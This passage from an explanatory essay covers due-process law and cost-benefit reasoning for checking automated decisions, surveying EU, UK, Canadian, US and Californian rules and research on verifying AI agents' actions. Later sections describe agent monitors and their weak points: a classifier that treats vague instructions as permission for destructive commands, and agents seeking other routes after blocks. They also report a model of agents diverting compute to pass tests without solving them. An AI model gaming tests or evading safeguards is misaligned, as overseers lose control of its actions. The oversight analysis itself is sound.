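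Under the marginal rule, the school would skip the checks. Mashaw's argument supports doing them, because the school is accusing a young person of something shameful and a check gives her a chance to answer. Huq's reasoning would favour spending the $20,000 on fixing whatever led to the two mistakes, perhaps by getting a clearer camera. That might protect more innocent students, but it would give the other 998 no chance to say that someone else started the fight.

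American law requires roughly this meeting. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that schools must tell students facing suspensions of up to ten days what the charge is and, if they deny it, explain the evidence and let them give their side. The Court was also worried about mistakes, so *Goss* doesn't show that it would have required a meeting that prevents almost no mistakes. *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) comes closer, because the Court held that students suspended without a proper hearing could recover nominal damages of up to a dollar, even if they deserved the suspension. The dollar is a token acknowledgment that the students' right was violated, not a measure of what a hearing is worth.

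A defender of cost-benefit reasoning can count being heard as a benefit. The school should then hold the meetings if being heard is worth at least $18 to the average student, which seems quite likely. The defender has now conceded that accuracy isn't everything, but on this view the student still has no right to a meeting, because she would probably lose it if it cost $500.

The $18 is also hard to estimate. Huq cites privacy research in which people valued their information differently depending on whether they were asked what they would pay to protect it or what they would accept to reveal it. The same could easily happen with hearings. What people would pay also depends on how much money they have, so a school that relied on it might conclude that poor students care less about being heard. And if the school counts only how students feel afterwards, it would value a pretend meeting as much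 as a real one.

The other reply is to set a fixed minimum and weigh costs against benefits only for checks above it. The school must always tell students the charge, show them the evidence and listen to them. Whether it must also let them bring a lawyer or question the teacher depends on what those steps would cost and what they would prevent. The cost-benefit side then has to accept that some checks are required even when they fail the marginal rule, and those who argue from dignity have to accept that officials may refuse any check above the minimum because it costs too much.

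People who support a minimum still have to agree on what it contains. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* lists four things: a chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation of the decision and an appeal. Together they would require more than the meeting in *Goss* and cost more. The paper's exception for trivial or routine cases also makes cost a consideration again, because someone has to decide which cases, such as parking tickets, are too small to deserve all four.

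Both replies probably lead to the same answer about the ten-minute meeting, but they differ on whether people may sell their rights. The same chapter imagines a state that offers disability recipients an extra $20 a month if they let software search their social media for signs that they can work and, if it finds any, stop their benefits with no appeal. If a hearing is just one benefit among others, a recipient who would rather have the $20 should be free to take it. The chapter says courts should refuse to enforce the bargain, because poor people shouldn't be induced to give up basic rights even if they might be better off by some measure.

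The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that a state can't grant a benefit with a term that lets officials take it away without due process. It is less clear whether a state could get the same result through a separate deal in which people sell their right to a check. If people could sell a fixed minimum of checking, it would give the least protection to those who most need the money.

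### When the procedure does the harm

Extra procedure can also wrong people. In *Undue Process* (2005), Samaha calls procedure excessive when its burdens outweigh its value to the people involved, the state or both. He counts delay, uncertainty and prolonged conflict among those burdens.

His example is Terri Schiavo, whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state. Her husband said she would not have wanted a feeding tube to keep her alive, and her parents disagreed. Florida's courts sided with her husband. In 2005, after seven years of litigation, Congress passed a law for this one case that sent the parents' claims to a federal court. The federal courts declined to order the tube put back while they considered the claims, and she died. More hearings would have prolonged treatment she did not want if her husband was right, but might have saved her life if her parents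 were. Nobody could tell whether more hearings would wrong her without first answering the question they were supposed to settle.

Samaha doubted that people have a fundamental right against too much procedure. He thought saving money or avoiding hassle matters less than dignity, especially when officials and anonymous taxpayers bear the burden. He also distrusted judges who complain about excessive procedure in their own courts, since they would enjoy having fewer cases. In a longer article with the same main title, Samaha (2006) was more sympathetic, arguing that a constitutional limit on procedure could be as attractive as the familiar requirement of enough procedure, but that successful claims should be rare.

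Courts have been most receptive to complaints about delay. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that taking nearly four years to decide a disability claim violated due process, although the agency said it lacked the resources to go faster.

Delay also changes the argument about dignity, because giving one person a longer hearing may make others wait longer for theirs. Suppose an agency has 1,000 hours of hearing time a year and receives 1,000 cases a year, which take an hour each. If it lengthens every hearing to 90 minutes, it can hear only 667 of them. After three years, 1,000 people are waiting, and someone who joins the queue will wait 18 months. The people in the queue have the same interest in being heard as those whose hearings became longer, and some may be living without benefits while they wait.

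The agency could hire more hearing officers, and Samaha notes that the best remedy for delay may be more resources rather than less procedure. If it can't, giving each person a right to a longer hearing makes other people wait longer for theirs. A fixed minimum therefore has to be short enough for the agency to hear everyone while a hearing can still make a difference.

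## What do current laws require before an automated decision takes effect?

Several governments have set minimum checks for automated decisions. Some rules specify the check in advance, such as having two people confirm a face match. Others require an agency to fit its checks to the risk, much as the Mathews test does.

### A fixed trigger or a judgment each time

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a year, and having an official review one costs $20. A review prevents an average of $100 of harm in each of 1,000 serious cases and $5 in each of the other 9,000. The agency would do best to review only the serious cases, but if identifying them takes $10 of staff time per decision, the sorting costs more than the net gain from the reviews. A cruder rule, such as requiring review of every decision that stops a benefit, might pick out 900 of the serious cases and 600 of the others.

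| Rule | Cases reviewed | Harm prevented | Cost of sorting and reviewing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | $145,000 | $200,000 | −$55,000 |
| Assess each case, review the serious ones | 1,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | −$20,000 |
| Review every decision that stops a benefit | 1,500 | $93,000 | $30,000 | $63,000 |

The crude rule misses 100 serious cases and wastes money on 600 others, but it is still much better than assessing each case. Individual assessment would be better only if it cost less than $1.70 per case.

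The crude rule is also harder to evade. An agency that gave claimants' losses a tenth of their real weight would value a serious review at $10, review nothing, and say it had balanced the interests carefully. An auditor could not easily prove otherwise, but could count how many benefits the agency stopped and how many of those decisions an official reviewed.

A badly chosen trigger for safeguards can still do a lot of damage. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) criticised a draft of US federal rules that attached one package of safeguards to any AI with a meaningful influence on benefit decisions. The same package might apply to software that turns scanned forms into text and to software that rejects claims by itself. They want agencies to weigh each safeguard's benefits against its cost, as in *Mathews*.

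The case against a right to opt out of even trivial software rests partly on how badly the existing system works. Nearly half of the denials of federal food assistance in 2022 were either wrong or made without proper notice. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the share of benefits paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%. If many claimants opted out, an agency would have to run two systems side by side, and everyone would wait longer.

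This is a strong argument against requirements that apply whenever an agency uses AI, but a weaker one against requirements that depend on what happens to the claimant. Martin and colleagues themselves think full automation deserves more scrutiny than a search tool, and a legislator could write that distinction into a fixed rule.

### Two people for a face match, but not yet

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in important areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but for most of these systems it does not specify how many people must review a decision.

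Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone using the system may act on it. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. Separate confirmation should help, though two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

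The EU AI Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the two-person requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the main uses of biometric identification software, and a wrong match there can lead to an arrest. Private operators have no such exception and can't skip the second person because of the cost.

None of these duties applies in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Legislators therefore weighed the burden of the checks once, for everyone,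 when they changed the date.

For systems already in use before those dates, the rules will generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore keep an old hiring system running for years without meeting the new requirements, which gives it a reason not to redesign the system even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

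### When does a human count?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers more than AI, because automated processing ranges from simple programs following fixed rules to systems that learn, as Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) point out in *EU AI Act and GDPR*.

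An organisation may leave the decision to software under three exceptions: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision afterwards, give their own view, and demand that a human intervene.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by paying an employee to press "approve" on whatever the software recommends and then claiming that a person decided. The leading ruling, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, dealt with a related gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay loans, and a bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the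 decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have been answerable under Article 22, because a person at the bank made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied the score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer, but it brings back some case-by-case judgment, because a court has to find out how heavily the lender relied on the score. This is easy if the lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but much harder if a loan officer reads the score along with ten other documents.

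Britain had the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow significant automated decisions if organisations tell people about them, let people respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. This moves much of the checking from before the decision to after it. Restrictions remain tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

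The British rules apply when there has been no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and ministers can further define the phrase in regulations, according to FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy*. Those regulations could require a reviewer with the time, evidence and authority to disagree, or they could require much less.

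California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then tell the worker about the system and the human review. The law does not take effect until 1 July 2027.

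The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and it lets the reviewer work from the same data as the software. If a faulty door sensor recorded a worker as absent, a manager who rereads the sensor's log will repeat the mistake. The law also allows the manager to use witness interviews or the worker's output, which would be much more likely to expose the fault.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* quotes his complaint that the bill imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Martin and colleagues made a similar objection to the federal draft. The 2026 law kept a fixed check but applied it to fewer decisions.

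### Canada's four levels

Before launching an automated decision system, a Canadian federal department fills in a questionnaire about the system's design, data and effects, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes how lasting and reversible the effects of decisions are at each level.

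| Level | Typical effect of a decision | Outside review of the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | Software |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Software |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting the experts. The department's top official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. Amendments in June 2025 aimed to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

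Under the directive, the experts examine the software once, before it goes into use, while the official decides every case at levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes clear that the rules also cover software that only assists an official, so a department can't avoid them by adding a person.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that carrying out the required measures does not change a project's level. A department therefore can't claim that expert review has made the software safe enough to decide without an official. But even proof that the software is very accurate doesn't remove the requirement for a human decision, so the department may end up paying for officials who make the results worse. The obvious way to evade the requirement is through the questionnaire that determines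 the level, because the department that wants the software answers it.

### America's single threshold

The main US federal rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget that replaced Biden administration guidance. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing. Some listed uses, including decisions on whether someone can keep a benefit, are presumed to be high-impact unless the agency rebuts this in writing.

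An agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it and assess its likely effects. Someone within the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Afterwards, the agency must monitor results, train staff, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

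An agency can avoid these requirements in two ways. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency follows the practices where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

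The first ground for a waiver makes sense on safety grounds alone, because an automatic shutdown that waited for a human signature might come too late. The second could allow waivers based indirectly on cost. Expense alone is not a listed reason, but an agency short of staff could say that having people review each case would halt its work. Publication at least lets outsiders challenge that claim.

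The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it doesn't cover a rule such as "stop the benefit if recorded earnings exceed $1,500." If the record is wrong, such a rule can ruin someone as easily as an AI system can. Canada's directive and GDPR Article 22 can both cover it.

### Stopping a disability benefit

Suppose a US federal agency wants to stop a recipient's payments because software read her medical records and concluded that she can work again. The memorandum lists this kind of decision, so the agency presumably tested the software and assessed its effects before using it. The agency must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, an appeal. But the memorandum does not clearly require an official to decide her case before the payments stop. For protection before then, she would have to rely on the statute governing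 her benefit and on the Constitution. Under *Mathews*, the Constitution entitles her to notice and a chance to reply in writing, but not necessarily to a hearing beforehand.

Suppose a Canadian federal department makes the same decision. If the questionnaire puts the software at level III, an official must make the final decision, and at least one outside expert must already have reviewed the software. The department must also tell her how to challenge the decision. At level II, the outside review is still required, but the software may stop her payments by itself.

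Canada's fixed levels differ partly by whether the harm is reversible, which Justices Powell and Brennan disagreed about in *Mathews*. A department will call a wrongful benefit cut-off reversible and short-term if it thinks of back pay, but hard to reverse if it thinks of George Eldridge losing his home. The department still has to make that judgment, but it does so once for the whole system, before it knows who the recipients will be, and has to publish the result.

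### What cost can excuse

Four of these six sets of rules apply in December 2026.

| Rules | What triggers the duty | Check required | Before or after the action? | Can cost excuse it? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI | Human oversight; two people for some biometric matches | Two-person check before | No, but some police and border uses are exempt | No |
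| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision by software alone | Human decision, unless an exception applies | Before; under some exceptions, after | No | Yes |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision by software alone | Notice, human intervention, chance to contest | Mostly after | No | Yes |
| Canada's directive | Federal decision system; duties rise with level | Expert review from level II; human decision from level III | Before | No | Yes |
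| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Testing, assessment, oversight, appeal | Testing before; appeal after | Indirectly, through a waiver | Yes |
| California SB 947 | Firing or discipline based mainly on software | Human corroboration | Before | No, but a union agreement can waive it | No |

"No" in the fifth column means only that an organisation can't skip the check by showing that it costs more than it saves. Proportionality still affects which decisions the rules cover and how demanding the check is. Canada builds proportionality into its levels, and the EU into its list of high-risk uses.

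A union agreement can waive California's law, and with it the required check, if the agreement meets certain conditions, including protections against management by algorithm, according to National Law Review's *California Passes No Robo Bosses Act*. A union can bargain for something better in return, which a single worker who needs the job probably can't.

### Do organisations comply?

There is little public evidence on compliance. The postponed European duties and the Californian law have no compliance record yet, and the British rules are less than a year old. The Government of Canada's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that people consulted during an earlier review of the directive asked the government to create a public register of automated systems, strengthen oversight and examine whether the existing requirements work. Those requests suggest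 that outsiders could not easily tell whether the requirements were working.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts simple checklists with expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a benefits office has a trained reviewer and a button for overruling the software, but an office whose reviewer approves everything would also pass. To detect this, the inspector could plant 50 wrong decisions among the reviewer's cases and count how many she stops.

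The experiment takes more resources than a checklist, and a regulator can't run it in every office. The regulator could use checklists widely and save experiments for systems that can do serious harm, or for offices where reviewers almost never disagree with the software. A low rate of disagreement might only mean that the software is good, but the rate is easy to measure and the inspector can use it to decide where to plant the errors.

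## How can an AI agent decide when to stop and verify?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending messages, editing files or paying invoices. Legislators can set one check for a whole class of decisions, but an agent may take hundreds of different actions in a day. A person or program has to decide whether each action should go ahead, wait for a check or be blocked.

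The simplest approach is to ask a person every time. A program can instead use the value of information to work out what each check is worth. Wang and colleagues built such a program, called AMV-Guard, and reported tests of it in October 2026.

### From a stored fact to a decision

AMV-Guard sits between the agent and its tools and examines only actions that change something or affect the outside world. Suppose an agent is about to text a password to a client using a phone number it stored two months ago.

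AMV-Guard first finds the facts that the action depends on. It gets candidates from both an AI model and a set of rules based on the tools' specifications. For the text message to the client, the number must still be the client's and the phone must have a signal. The message doesn't depend on the Wi-Fi, so the program ignores a stored fact about it even if that fact is probably out of date.

Next, the program estimates the chance that each fact is wrong. It does this with a statistical model fitted to earlier cases where the truth was known. The model uses the fact's age, its source, any conflicting evidence and the AI model's confidence. The program then assigns a value to the harm that acting on a wrong fact would cause, such as a failed task or a message to the wrong person. If two wrong facts would lead to the same harm, the program counts that harm once.

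Finally, it runs a check only if the result could improve the decision by more than the check costs. In the main tests, declining cost 1 unit of loss and a simple check cost 0.1. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the client's number is out of date and that texting a stranger the password would cost 5 units. The expected costs are

send without checking: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

decline: 1

run a perfect check, then send if the number is right: 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

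The check is clearly worthwhile. But if the message were a lunch invitation, and the agent would lose only 0.2 units by sending it to a stranger and 1 unit by declining to send it, sending would be better even if the number were certainly wrong. No result could change the decision, so the program would skip the check.

After each result, AMV-Guard recalculates the chances and decides whether to run another check. If the chance that a required fact is false reaches 95%, it rejects the action and tells the agent why, so the agent can propose a different one. It also refuses any action with an expected loss above 0.5 units, or with more than a 5% chance of a loss that large.

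During development, all safe actions went ahead when the program could plan for two checks, but only 17% did with that feature switched off.

### What the tests measured

The main tests used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. An agent first stored facts it had seen. The researchers then secretly changed some of those facts, or made some checks unreliable or unavailable, and recorded the first action the agent proposed from memory. They ran 640 such cases three times each.

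| Method | Verification cost | Harmful actions approved | Cases where an action went ahead | Task success | Raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 66.67% | 100% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| Choose checks in advance | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

Verification cost is the average price of the checks in each case, before the program converts it into units of loss. "Harmful actions approved" is the share of cases in which a method let the agent's original action run even though it was harmful. It excludes the 40 cases, out of 640, in which the agent chose the wrong action or misunderstood the request from the start. Raw harm covers all 640 cases and every action that ran.

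The excluded cases account for most of AMV-Guard's 7.03% raw harm. The program checks whether the facts behind an action are true, so it can miss an action that is based on true facts but that the user never asked for. However, the raw harm figure represents 45 of the 640 cases, and at least five of those must have come from elsewhere, probably from actions the agent proposed after the program rejected its first attempt. The approval measure doesn't count those later actions either.

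AMV-Guard's advantage over checking everything is partly due to a weak baseline. The check-everything method set no limit on the remaining risk, so after running the available checks, it could approve an action based on an unreliable one. Choosing checks in advance is a fairer comparison, because that method used the same estimates as AMV-Guard and also approved no harmful original actions. Compared with that method, AMV-Guard had a 33.9% lower verification cost and allowed slightly more actions to go ahead.

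AMV-Guard approved every safe original action. It let only 44.17% of cases proceed, but two-thirds of the original actions were harmful. In another 31.83% of cases, the agent finished after feedback without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24% the program finally declined. Checking everything let an action through in 62.67% of cases. Excluding those where the original action was harmful (23.67% of all cases) leaves 39%, which is less than AMV-Guard's 44.17%.

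Task success is a poor guide to safety here. Without checks, the agent succeeded in 68% of cases and did harm in 69%, so it did both in at least 37%.

The savings also varied with the AI model behind the agent. They were 42.3% and 58.9% for two other models, but task success fell from 74.79% to 70.16% with the second.

### A harder test

Wang and colleagues also tried the core of AMV-Guard on 100 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, each with up-to-date and outdated memories. This version treated everything an action depended on as a single fact with a single check, so the experiment did not test how well the program finds facts or chooses among several checks.

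| Method | Verification cost | Harmful actions approved | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 18.95% | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 5.600 | 6.32% | 11.0% |
| Choose checks in advance | 2.655 | 8.42% | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 2.090 | 7.89% | 28.0% |

AMV-Guard again cost less than choosing checks in advance, this time by 21.3%, but it no longer stopped every harmful action. Its slightly lower task success could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Checking everything let the fewest harmful actions through, but the agent then completed only 11% of its tasks.

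The program can't check a fact it doesn't find. In tests with unfamiliar tools, data formats and wording, it found 92% to 96% of the critical facts and approved harmful actions in 8% to 15% of cases.

How often an agent stops to verify also depends on how large it assumes the loss from a harmful action would be. In another experiment, the researchers kept the actions and evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. When the loss was set to high, AMV-Guard ran checks in 62.8% of cases and let no harmful actions through. When it was set to medium, AMV-Guard ran checks in 15.8%, and harmful actions went ahead in 64.2%. A company that underestimates a loss could therefore suffer many more such losses. The simulations also leave out consequences such as reputational damage, and Wang and colleagues say the program is no substitute for human approval of irreversible actions.

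### Asking a person every time

AMV-Guard needs prices, probabilities and a list of available checks. If a person must approve every action, none of these are needed, but that person has to read the requests.

In the experiment with planted commands, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while its automated classifier caught 89%. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of harm, an average of $1 per command. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands saves about 14 cents per command. Ten seconds of attention from someone paid $60 an hour costs about 17 cents, so the review isn't worth it. If the reviewer caught 89%, the same ten seconds would save about 89 cents and be well worth it.

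Adding a person after the classifier would not have helped much. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

Usage data suggests that many people no longer review individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's programming assistant start with permission prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully.

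Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and see more approval prompts. The sample was not representative, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

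Users of Anthropic's assistant reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. A plan is easier to judge because it shows where the steps lead, but many users may reject plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. A user who approves a plan also can't be sure that the agent will follow it.

### Fixed tiers

Designers can save people's attention by deciding in advance which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run large computations. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where it could change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

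Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement. Read-only tools and edits inside the project run freely, and the user can review the edits afterwards in a record of changes. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, where a quick filter flags anything suspicious and a slower stage re-examines only the flagged actions.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed errors, 52 real overreaching actions |
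|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Either stage can clear an action, so this is parallel approval, which usually means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to about 40. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified a destructive command but wrongly treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission to run it.

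When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person steps in, so the agent can't keep trying until the classifier misses something.

A check can correctly reject an action without being able to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which prevents the action. It also recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record of editing files is therefore no reason to let the agent delete databases.

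A verification step protects only against the actions it checks. Many users of Anthropic's assistant had set a rule approving every command that runs a Python program, which can do almost anything. Anthropic ignores such broad rules when the classifier is on, so the classifier still checks those commands.

Fixed tiers are easy to inspect, and nobody has to estimate a probability for each action. But they treat all actions in a tier alike, so a rule that lets an agent send messages applies equally to a message with a lunch invitation and one with a password. A designer can combine fixed tiers with analysis of individual actions, as AMV-Guard does by using a fixed rule to select the actions worth analysing.

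### Stopping when confidence is low

Another option is to let the agent act until its confidence drops below a set level. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) suggests low confidence as one trigger for human review of AI research, alongside unusual results, reaching a limit on computing time and starting a new stage of work. Review could range from automated tests to random samples and, for the most important claims, a full human evaluation.

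A confidence threshold works only if confidence is lower when the agent is wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the raw confidence scores instead of its fitted estimates, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.83% of cases. With the fitted estimates, it approved no harmful actions in the same test. Fitting the estimates requires records of which facts turned out to be wrong. With only a tenth of those records, AMV-Guard approved harmful actions in 3.4% of cases and stopped 14% of safe actions.

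Even an accurate confidence estimate doesn't measure how much harm a wrong action would do. In the experiment that varied losses, a rule based on uncertainty alone ran checks in every case, including those with trivial losses, but still let harmful actions through in 28.2% of the medium- and high-loss cases.

### Which rules can code check?

A program can check a phone number fairly easily by comparing it with an up-to-date record. Other conditions need judgement. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can check whether it met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires interpretation.

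Someone has to sort the conditions into those two kinds, and an agent that works under thousands of regulations may have to do it while running. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether AI models can do this by having four models label 832 conditions. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions taken from the EU AI Act and American financial rules.

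A model can be cautious with one text and not with another, so choosing the most cautious model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o wrongly said that code could settle 1% of the conditions needing judgement in the regulations, but 71% of those in a set of rules for an AI agent. Leaving a judgement to code is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, which only wastes money by using an AI model for something like comparing two dates. A program that only looks for the word "conflict" will pass every disclosure that contains it, and nobody will know that materiality was never assessed.

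Requiring all four models to agree helps less than one would hope. When they unanimously said that code could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% on the agent's rules, where they tended to make the same mistakes. Rhodes therefore treats agreement as a nomination. A program then writes the proposed check and tests it in three ways:

- The check may read only data that the agent can't alter.
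- Its result must change when someone changes the relevant data.
- Its result must stay the same when someone merely rewords the record.

This rejects most of the conditions that the models wrongly agreed on, but it also leaves fewer conditions for code to handle. The accuracy figures are less certain than they look, because an AI model supplied the "correct" labels for the real rules. A person also sorted 53 of the financial rules, and the models disagreed about those too, which gives some independent support.

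### Cheap agents and expensive reviewers

If code can't check whether a condition is met, a person may have to, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this will become harder to afford. Early AI products spread fastest in tasks such as chatting and writing short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. As agents take on longer work, more tasks become almost free to automate but too expensive to verify, because expert checking doesn't get cheaper.

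Automating routine work may also leave fewer experts able to check it later, because junior staff learn to spot mistakes by doing that work. Firms still profit from unverified agents, partly because others bear some of the harm.

A cheaper agent doesn't in itself make checking less worthwhile. A $20 review that prevents $225 of expected loss is worth buying whether the agent costs $5 or five cents. But the volume of work to check grows as agents get cheaper. A reviewer who can check 100 payments a day covers all of an agent's work if it makes 100 payments a day, but only 1% if it makes 10,000. The company can hire more reviewers, but if they are scarce, their wages will rise until some reviews are no longer worth the price. The prediction therefore depends on how scarce reviewers become, which we can't infer from the falling price of computing.

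Mo roughly estimates that if the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months and human checking capacity stays constant, the gap between them could grow by a factor of about 250 to 30,000 in five years. But longer tasks are not always harder to check. For example, a computer can verify some mathematical proofs in much less time than it took to find them.

Software can take over part of the checking, as Anthropic's classifier does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. The unanimous mistakes Rhodes found are an example, but the classifier still caught far more planted commands than people did.

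*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that firms always buy too little verification. In its theoretical model, an AI agent divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. The agent values both its test score and the firm's profit. The more computing power agents divert in total, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every firm.

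Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion to an unauthorised task less attractive. If all owners buy more, agents do more useful work, firms want more staff to complement that work, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes agents back towards the unauthorised task and undoes part of the benefit. Extra verification can then cost more than it is worth to society, so owners do not always buy too little.

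The argument assumes that the amount of AI stays the same. Pinter also finds that people can be better off if firms together move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because this reduces both diversion and the shared risk without cutting useful production. A firm planning to run 100 agents might run 99 and spend the difference on checking them. A firm has too little reason to do this alone, since other firms get most of the benefit from the lower risk.
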